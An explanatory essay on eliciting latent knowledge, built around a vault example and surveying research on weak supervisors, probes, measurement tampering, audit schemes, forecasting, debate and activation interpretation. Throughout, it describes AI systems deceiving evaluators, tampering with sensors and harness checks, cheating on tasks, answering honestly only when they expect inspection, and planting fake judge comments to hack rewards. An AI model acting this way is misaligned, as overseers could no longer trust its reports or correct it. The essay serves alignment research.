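Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample to this idea in which a more careful robber first makes sure that the camera will show a diamond whatever happens, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter penalized for taking longer could therefore stop as soon as it had established either that the diamond would be safe or that people would think so. If that shortcut ever saved time in training, the penalty would favor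 it, and the reporter would then say the diamond was safe while the robber took it.

Another proposal was to penalise a reporter that would work with many different predictors. The penalty is meant to catch a simulator, which only has to locate the footage in whichever predictor it is attached to, while a translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. Memorising the predictor is easy if it is simple to describe, and even a very large net can be simple to describe if, say, it models every atom using the same few laws.

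Each of these counterexamples describes a possible AI for which a penalty would fail, and several require an AI whose concepts are very different from human ones. They don't show that a penalty would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues concluded that penalties could narrow the range of situations in which training favors the simulator, and they thought computation penalties would be more promising when combined with a penalty for inconsistent answers. How much the remaining situations matter depends on how real models behave.

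### What models learn from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments on this in 2023. They replaced the human evaluator with a small language model and the advanced AI with a larger one. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with mistakes. The large model, or student, trained on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trained on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They reported the *performance gap recovered*:

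$$\text{PGR} \;=\; \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, helped a great deal on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median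 PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The supervisors' labels contained errors, so students would have earned a better training score by copying them than by answering correctly. The students did not fully copy the errors, which is good evidence that training favors some solutions for reasons other than their score. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

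The preference was weaker than it looks, though. Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited data would end up imitating its supervisor exactly. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this by proving bounds on the student's error. The bounds imply that the supervisor needs to be good and that training should not go on too long.

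Burns and colleagues also noted that the supervisors in their experiments were probably harder to simulate than human supervisors will be. A large language model has probably learned little about the mistakes of the particular smaller model that supervises it, whereas future systems will probably understand human behavior very well. The human simulator, the failure that Christiano and colleagues described, may therefore have been easier to avoid in these experiments than it will be when the supervisors are human.

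### From easy questions to hard ones

The weak-to-strong experiments used flawed labels on every kind of question. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested the remedy by training some models only on correctly labeled easy questions and others on hard ones, then evaluating both on hard questions. Training on easy questions recovered 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard questions gave over no supervision, though the benefit seemed to shrink when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large enough.

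Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute this. They argue that earlier studies relied too much on human ideas of difficulty and divided questions too coarsely. They took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated a difficulty $\beta$ for each question and an ability $\theta$ for each model, so that the probability of a correct answer is

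$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training.

Kordi and colleagues' measure of difficulty had little to do with what people find hard. On most benchmarks, it was almost unrelated to school grade, question length or the number of steps in a solution. This matters for ELK because developers would sort questions by what people can answer, and the questions they most want to ask are hard for people and easy for the model. The hardest group in the experiment instead contains questions that most models get wrong. A model that fails on these may not know the answer, in which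 case its failure isn't dishonest.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how far skill carries over, and neither directly measures whether honesty does. Testing that requires a model that knows the right answer and has a reason to give a different one.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

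Mallen and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, on Alice's questions only. On those questions, the model's answer is also the correct answer, so a probe that tracks either one fits the training data. This is a small-scale version of the ambiguity between the translator and the simulator. Testing the probe on Bob's questions, where the two answers can differ, shows which one it has learned to track.

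Probes on the middle layers of the network mostly tracked the truth. The best kind recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind recovered 75% of the gap and scored 0.79, against a ceiling of 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every true statement ranks above every false one. Probes on later layers were less reliable, and some tracked what the model was going to say.

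This is encouraging because nothing in the training data favored tracking the truth over tracking Bob's answers. But Mallen and colleagues used only a light round of extra training to teach Bob's mistakes to models that had already learned the correct answers from ordinary text. A model that had learned to satisfy a mistaken evaluator throughout a much longer training process might have a different internal structure.

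In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which probes like these go wrong. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested how well it judged solutions to school mathematics problems. They also tested several methods that use no labels.

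In one test, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell for every method, and by more than 10 percentage points for most. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. In another test, the question was whether a political statement was correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its factual correctness.

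Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature stands out most in the model, which is not always truth. Someone's opinion stood out more than punctuation did, which adds to the concern about human simulators. A result on computer security is more hopeful. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the same scale at telling malicious commands from safe ones with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not describe current systems well.

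### Telling the model who is judging

The methods so far either keep unreliable feedback out of training or include it in the hope that the model won't learn its errors. In August 2026, Harris and colleagues tried *evaluation-conditioned training*, which keeps the flawed feedback but attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the trained model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model learns how answers should vary with the evaluator and can extend the pattern to this better one.

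In the first experiment, a small language model learned to write about politics from articles labeled with their slant, either progressive or conservative. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which did not appear in training. A separate AI model judged the replies to 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached a topic from opposite sides.

| Training | Even-handed replies |
|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% |
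| Labels shuffled at random | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on slanted articles | 82.0% |

Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage the slanted articles had done. The judge and the model that wrote the articles came from the same model family, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures only as a sign of the effect's direction.

The second experiment is closer to ELK, because the answers are plainly true or false. A model saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing, where $s$ represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw a label giving its value. In use, the label was 0.

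Without labels, the model agreed with wrong answers 47.9% of the time. With correct labels, the average fell to 21.6%, but the model learned to use the label in only six of the nine training runs. In the other three, it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

The reward makes this test easier than it first appears. Whenever $s$ was below 1, telling the truth already earned more reward than agreeing. The model therefore saw many training examples that paired a low label with a reward for honesty, and it only had to continue the pattern from 0.5 down to 0. In the vault example, every available evaluator sees only the picture, so no label would be paired with a reward for reporting a concealed theft. Developers could still describe an evaluator who sees the floor sensor, and the model might understand what such an evaluator would want. But the model could get the same training scores by learning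 to give whatever answer people would *expect* that evaluator to approve.

### Only known answers can test honesty

All these experiments are limited to questions the researchers can answer, because someone has to know the truth to check whether a model tells it. The researchers hide the answers from a simulated evaluator, such as a small model or a probe trained only on easy examples. Mallen and colleagues say they could not run their experiment on questions that human experts cannot answer, because they would have no way to measure success. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* likewise had to use questions that people had labelled reliably.

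It may be unusually easy to get honest answers to questions whose answers people already know. Language models learn from text written by people, which contains correct answers as well as mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their models may have been easy to bring up to human-level performance because they had seen so many examples of it. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in the text as an answer. A model might have worked it out only to predict something else, and it might be harder to elicit. A model that seems to generalise to hard questions may also have just memorised the answers, which is difficult to rule out.

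Knowing the answers can also make a method look better than it is. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct labels many times while improving their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process. Developers could not make such adjustments for a question nobody can answer. Canavan and colleagues stress that a method could therefore fail unnoticed until the failure did serious harm.

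The developers of the vault could run the same kind of test by stealing the diamond themselves. Suppose they stage 100 thefts that fool the camera, and the agent reports every one. An agent that missed more than about 3% of such thefts would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, so the developers could be fairly confident that their agent's miss rate is lower. But that figure holds only for thefts like the ones they staged, and they cannot stage a theft that uses a method they haven't thought of.

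## Bringing more facts within the developers' reach

Developers can also try to observe the hidden fact. Once they can see whether the diamond is there, the training objective can depend on that fact, and rewarding true answers favours honesty. In the causal influence diagram, this adds an arrow into the score. The arrow might come from a new sensor, from an outcome that becomes known later, or from someone who knows more than the person at the screen. Developers can also keep the same observations and help the evaluator interpret them.

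### More sensors

In the small vault, a cable from the floor sensor to the developers' screen would be enough. Over 1,000 cases, an honest agent would then earn all 1,000 points, and an agent that agrees with the camera would earn 970.

Few instruments are this good. Suppose the developers instead add a second camera, which also misses 30% of thefts. If the cameras fail independently, only 9% of thefts escape both, and concealed thefts fall from 30 to 9. But a good replica would look real on both cameras, and the number would stay at 30. A set of scales under the pedestal would probably help more than another camera, because a replica that looks right may weigh the wrong amount.

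These figures assume that the thieves come from outside. The SmartVault's AI is more dangerous, because its search might find plans that fool every sensor at once. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but did not want to depend on them, because they might fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also thought it unnecessarily dangerous to make the owners keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

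Better instruments can reveal more facts to the developers, but some will stay hidden. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a 2022 contest for proposed solutions, describes a thief who blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and the footage shows nothing odd. A camera with twice the frame rate would catch the tenth attempt but miss the eleventh.

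### When several measurements are false

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied what developers can still learn when an AI might interfere with all their instruments. They built four sets of test cases. One set represents a vault as a Python list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three checks then measure the shine and hardness of the contents and look for the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description.

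All three checks can pass when the diamond is gone. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the other two checks always succeed. Of the 20,000 complicated cases in the training data, 10% were false successes like this and 40% were real ones. The task was to tell them apart using only the measurements and a separate set of 5,000 cases simple enough to rule out tampering.

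Some of the methods relied on the fact that tampering often fools only some of the checks. If one check reports a diamond and another does not, something odd has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a model's internal activity in such cases, then used it on cases where every check passed. This did best on a set of stories about AIs with profit targets, though it was far from perfect. In the Python vault, four methods beat the simple baselines but did not match a classifier trained on the true answers. On programs that pass their tests but contain bugs, no method closed much of the gap between the baselines and such a classifier.

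Imperfect sensors can be useful because their readings sometimes contradict one another. This helps less against an AI that tampers with the sensors flawlessly, since it would leave no contradictions to learn from.

Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their test cases by hand, but researchers can now collect examples from working AI agents. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 331 tasks that an agent can pass by cheating and 3,632 records of agents doing so. The language model GPT-5.4 read the records and rated how suspicious they looked. When it could see the agent's full reasoning, which was in effect an extra sensor, it scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the actions and their results, its score for cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.88.

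The effects of tampering can also outlast the task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers agents that rewrite the software around them, including the code that checks their work. Later versions inherit those changes, so a disabled check can stay disabled and the damage can build up.

### Opening some of the vaults

The most reliable sensor is a person who opens the vault and looks, but this may be impractical to do every time. Suppose the developers open a randomly chosen share $q$ of the vaults after the agent has answered. If they open the vault, they give 1 point for a true answer; otherwise, they give 1 point for an answer that matches the camera.

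The two ways of scoring give different results only in a concealed theft, when the floor sensor reads "gone" and the camera shows a diamond. The answer "gone" then earns a point if the developers open the vault, and "present" earns one if they don't, so their average scores are $q$ and $1-q$. The honest answer therefore scores higher on average only if $q$ is more than one half.

Developers who can't afford to open half the vaults could make the opened cases count for more. If each opened case counts $w$ times as much as the others, honesty pays better when

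$$wq > 1-q, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Opened cases must count more than 19 times as much as unopened ones if $q$ is 5%, and more than 99 times as much if $q$ is 1%. The developers could also ignore the camera and score only the cases they open. When a theft is concealed, the answer "gone" then scores $q$ on average and "present" scores nothing, so any positive $q$ is enough to favor "gone".

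| Scoring when developers open 5% of vaults | Average points for "gone" in a concealed theft | Average points for "present" |
|---|---|---|
| All cases count equally | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Opened cases count 19 times as much | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Opened cases count 20 times as much | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Only opened cases count | 0.05 | 0 |

Developers still have to open many vaults, because concealed thefts are rare. If they open 50 vaults out of 1,000, they will find one or two concealed thefts on average. To find 30 at the same audit rate, they would need to open 1,000 vaults out of 20,000. Giving each discovery a larger weight does not produce more discoveries, so the training signal depends on a handful of cases.

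The developers can do better by using the agent's answer to choose which vaults to open. Suppose that when the camera shows a diamond, they always open the vault if the agent says "gone" and open a small random share $r$ of the vaults if it says "present". In a concealed theft, "gone" now scores a full point, while "present" scores $1-r$ on average. A false alarm scores nothing, because the developers open the vault and find the diamond. Honesty therefore scores higher for any positive $r$. With $r$ at 1%, an honest agent causes about 39 openings in 1,000 cases, of which 30 confirm thefts and 9 are random checks. But honesty gains only 0.01 points per concealed theft, so training might be slow to favor it.

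### When the agent can tell which vaults will be opened

All of this assumes that the agent cannot predict the random openings. The probability that matters is the one the agent assigns to an opening in the current case, given everything it can see.

Suppose developers using the simple rule open 60% of the vaults, but their inspectors work only during the day. An agent that can see the clock can predict that nobody will open a vault at night, so it scores highest by reporting the floor sensor during the day and agreeing with the camera at night. Opening more than half of the vaults overall therefore does not ensure that honesty scores highest. If only opened cases count, the training score does not depend on the agent's answers at night.

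Less obvious clues would work just as well. For example, inspectors might prefer vaults near the office or ones with expensive stones. Developers can guard against this by choosing which cases to inspect at random, after the agent has answered. But random selection cannot hide the difference between training and use, and an agent that recognises when training has ended is in the same position as one that can see the clock.

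In practice, a little checking can do more than the calculation for equally weighted cases suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training language models on another model's judgements of their work. The main problem was that the trained model learned to fool the evaluator, but adding even a minimal amount of reward based on correct answers stabilised training. This result is consistent with the calculation, which describes the policy that earns the most reward. Real training may stop before it reaches that policy, and a few rewards based on correct answers may be enough to steer it elsewhere.

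### Waiting for the outcome

Developers can sometimes learn a hidden fact by waiting. Nobody knows the result of an election when a model predicts it, but the result soon becomes public, and developers can then score the forecast against it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fairly small model trained on such scores matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1.

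Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow, so researchers use events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data. They hide from the model anything published after the forecast date. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions about such events. A separate model looked up the outcomes without access to the forecasts.

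They then tested the trained model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence. They used 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days before the result. Three layers of filters removed pages that might give away the answer. Their trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and better by a wider margin than three other leading models.

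This result is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster with no information could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and every model in the comparison did slightly worse. The questions were deliberately hard, but the market's own prices scored better, at 0.189. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.185 to 0.128.

Knowing the outcome does not guarantee a good training signal. In *Curating the Future*, a model trained directly on questions generated automatically from the news got worse. Careful selection of the questions fixed this.

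The learning algorithm can also spoil a proper scoring rule. *AlphaBet* (2026) explains how with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The standard version divides the differences in reward by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.7. Under the Brier rule, raising a forecast by 0.01 gains about 0.006 points if the event happens and loses about 0.014 if it doesn't. Over many such events the gains and losses cancel, so 0.7 is the best forecast. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size, and because the gain happens more often, training pushes the forecast towards 1. Turtel and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division.

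When the real outcome would take too long to observe, developers can show evaluators a simulated one. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw a simulation of what would follow from an AI consultant's advice before they rated it. The resulting models were more useful to people than models trained on immediate ratings. The method has trouble with long chains of cause and effect, and it depends on what the simulation includes. If a simulator of the vault forecast only the camera footage, it would still show the diamond after every concealed theft.

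Waiting helps only if the truth eventually comes out. The diamond's owner might take it to a jeweller next year and learn that it is a replica, which would let the developers correct the label. But if the replica fools the jeweller too, the label will stay wrong. The SmartVault's owners also want to know whether a plan is safe before they carry it out, so for the most dangerous plans they would learn the outcome too late.

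### Labels from someone who knows more

A person may know what happened because they did it. Christiano and colleagues suggested having a trusted person operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case.

This works in the small vault because an operator who takes the diamond and leaves a replica can label the case "gone" even though the camera shows a diamond. The case then distinguishes an agent that follows the floor sensor, which answers correctly, from one that agrees with the camera. The method takes the operator's time and carries the risk of letting people practise stealing the diamond.

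The SmartVault is harder because its reporter receives the whole sequence of actions as well as the footage. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give an answer that differs from the operator's label.

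Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who reasons as well as possible using everything people understand. This reporter checks for all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It makes mistakes only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, and an honest reporter would make the same mistakes. The operator's labels therefore don't favor an honest reporter over this one. Later, the SmartVault's AI might corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The careful observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter would say that the diamond was safe.

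The next idea was to use AI assistants to expand what people understand. Assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, as scientists do but faster. To keep the assistants safe, developers might train them only on tasks that break down into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can judge each part directly. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that this would work. An operator with this help could carry out and label thefts that nobody could have understood before.

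In their counterexample, gradient descent can teach a network facts that nobody could explain, and teaching people the same facts might take far more computation. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds into a certain shape could take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the computation needed to train the AI. Within that limit, the AI might learn facts that its assistants could not yet explain, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed person would miss any theft that depended on those facts.

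People could close this gap by adopting the best available model of the world. In a speculative method called *imitative generalisation*, developers search over changes to a person's model of the world and keep the change that lets the person make the best predictions. If the search is as efficient as gradient descent, the person should end up knowing as much as the AI.

The person would hope to learn about transistors while still knowing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. But the best model might not include these old concepts. In the worst case, it includes none of them, and the person can predict every frame of the footage but can't say whether it contains a real diamond.

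Christiano and colleagues thought this might be possible. They compared it to aliens handing us the code for a simulation of our universe. It might take us only a few years to find the parts that correspond to familiar objects, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands. But developers would still need a way to recognise the right correspondence, which is the translation problem they started with.

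These counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but each method still gives correct labels in more situations than the one before. How much this helps depends on how much less the best-informed evaluator knows than the AI, and researchers have begun to measure that gap by giving evaluators help.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. Its supporters hope that exposing a false claim will be easier than defending one.

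The judge may not have to check the whole argument. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. The judge asks each debater for the value halfway through. If they agree, the dispute must be in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After about ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a more general protocol, whose appeal is also that the judge can oversee computations far too long to carry out alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex problems.

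These results treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers any question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, aims to solve large problems with few questions to the oracle. Debate can greatly extend a person's judgement, but the oracle still has to answer the final question in a dispute. A judge who sees only the camera picture could not settle a dispute about the floor sensor. Debate, like confessions, can therefore make up for a lack of skill much more easily than for a lack of data.

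The reason to try it anyway is that many tasks are more like the long calculation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. The researchers trained a model on hard mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts, with and without a critic that argued against each solution. The same model played both solver and critic, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver lost.

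| What the solver's reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which Kenton and colleagues thought more important. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. Developers without the correct answers would not have known when to stop training.

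With no length limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing more and more. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Debate also took more training steps to reach its best accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped in three out of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The tasks were programming and visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw everything the critic saw. In the successful pairings, the judge's score improved by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from approving fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. A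 single critique gave almost all the benefit, so developers may not need a long exchange.

Results with human judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose which of two statements was true, both before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser made no significant difference to accuracy. Groups that combined their judgements in a weighted vote did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

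This is a real improvement, but a coin toss would be right half the time. Individual judges still chose the false statement in more than 40% of debates, which would leave many learnable mistakes in a training set. AI judges improved less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

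Debaters can also win for the wrong reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. They rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes the other, using tricks such as jargon, extra length or bad logic. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. They used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less affected. But training rewards debaters for winning, so it could teach them the same tricks.

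### Facts that no budget can reach

Friedl and colleagues accept that developers can sometimes make a hidden fact observable, but think developers will probably never be able to do this for every fact of interest. Some of the obstacles are practical, such as the cost of a better camera or another inspector, but others would remain even with an unlimited budget.

A past event may have left no trace. If somebody borrowed the diamond last Tuesday and put it back before anyone checked, opening the vault today won't reveal that it was gone. Developers could install a new sensor, but it would have no record of last Tuesday.

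Questions about what *would* have happened are out of reach for a different reason. Suppose the SmartVault's owners lock the doors on the AI's recommendation. They may then want to know whether the diamond would have been stolen if they had left the doors unlocked. They can compare many nights with the doors locked to many nights with them unlocked to find out how often each plan works, but they can never observe both plans on the same night.

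The Alignment Research Center points out that when tampering is possible, people's observations always leave many details of the situation open, including whether any tampering has occurred. Each new instrument may settle some of these questions, but people also have to know whether to trust it.

Even a complete view of the vault would not show developers what the agent believes. They would have to look inside the agent to see that.

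## Using the model's internal states as feedback

Even with new sensors and better-informed labellers, the developers still judge the agent from the outside. They can also look inside it, because it runs on their own computers, where they can record everything it computes. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, and they hope that others will try feedback based on a model's internals.

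As a neural network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every *token* (a word or part of a word). Developers can observe and record the activations, so a training objective can use them.

In the vault, an objective that uses the agent's activations can score a concealed theft differently from a safe diamond. The floor sensor's reading goes into the agent's network, so the activations differ between the two cases even though the picture and the answer "present" are the same in both.

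The developers still have to work out what the activations mean. Suppose they find one that is always 1 or 0. Over 1,000 cases, it is 0 in all 70 where the pedestal looks empty and in 30 of the 930 where the camera shows a diamond. The activation could be recording whether the diamond is there, or it could be copying the camera image but dropping to 0 at random about 3% of the time. To find out which, someone has to open some of those 30 vaults. Real networks are much harder to read, with thousands of activations in each layer.

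### Probes need labels

One way to interpret activations is to train a *probe*, the kind of simple classifier that Mallen and colleagues used on their quirky models. A basic probe gives the probability that a statement is true as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}},$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Developers run the network on statements they know to be true or false, record its activations, and adjust the weights until the probe's verdicts match the labels. The network itself doesn't change. They can then apply the probe to statements they cannot check.

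Training a probe on labels raises the same problem as training the agent, because neither training objective can depend directly on facts hidden from the developers. If the developers label the vault cases with their best guesses, a probe that tracks the camera picture will match more labels than one that tracks the floor reading. If they use only cases in which no theft was hidden from the camera, they cannot use the labels to tell the two probes apart.

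Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* why better data would not easily solve this. Labels have to come from settled questions, where many other properties go together with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. They had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained on plain statements such as "Penguins can fly". The probes were right over 80% of the time on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when the statements included a "not", even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. It is easy to add negations to a training set, but harder to find true statements that scientists reject.

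A probe has an advantage over an agent trained on the same labels. It is too simple to reason about what a person would conclude from a picture, so it can only find that conclusion if the network has already computed it. This may be why the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions mostly tracked the truth on hard ones. But a large language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and then on human approval, so it may well represent what people would think.

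### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe that predicts labels has found some pattern in the activations, but the pattern need not be anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what the probe reads off is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
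- *Coherence*: the verdicts fit together logically. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and the probe should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "not".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it decides what to output. Researchers can test this by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should.

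The negation failures show why accuracy is not enough. Coherence is not enough either, because the claims that most Westerners believe are also fairly consistent with each other.

Developers who want to ask about hidden facts depend most on uniformity, because it would let them train a probe on questions they can check and then trust it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the pattern that separated true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities. As with other tests of honesty, developers can check uniformity only where they already know the answers.

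Under the use condition, an agent in the small vault that only repeats what the camera shows has no belief about the theft, because it doesn't use the floor reading it receives. The SmartVault's predictor should meet the condition. It needs to keep track of a theft to forecast later footage, so changing "stolen" to "safe" in its activations should change the frames it predicts.

It is often unclear what such an edit should do in a general-purpose language model. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform people or deceive them, but what it says would differ between the two cases. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets the four conditions. In that case, saying that the model has beliefs would not be very useful, and a definition of honesty as reporting them would hardly apply.

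### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that the AI company Anthropic developed to interpret activations without labels for each fact. It works like this:

1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers copy its activations from one layer at one token.
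2. A module called the *verbalizer*, which starts as a copy of the same model, receives these activations and writes a description of a few paragraphs.
3. Another module, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training compares the rebuilt activations with the originals and adjusts both modules to make the difference smaller.

If $h$ is the original list of activations, $V$ the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

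$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that let the reconstructor reproduce the activations more accurately. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be faithful, because it only compares the original activations with the reconstructed ones. The description only has to carry information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor. A verbalizer could write "rose" whenever the diamond is safe and "tulip" whenever it is gone, and a reconstructor that had learned the code would rebuild the activations perfectly. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

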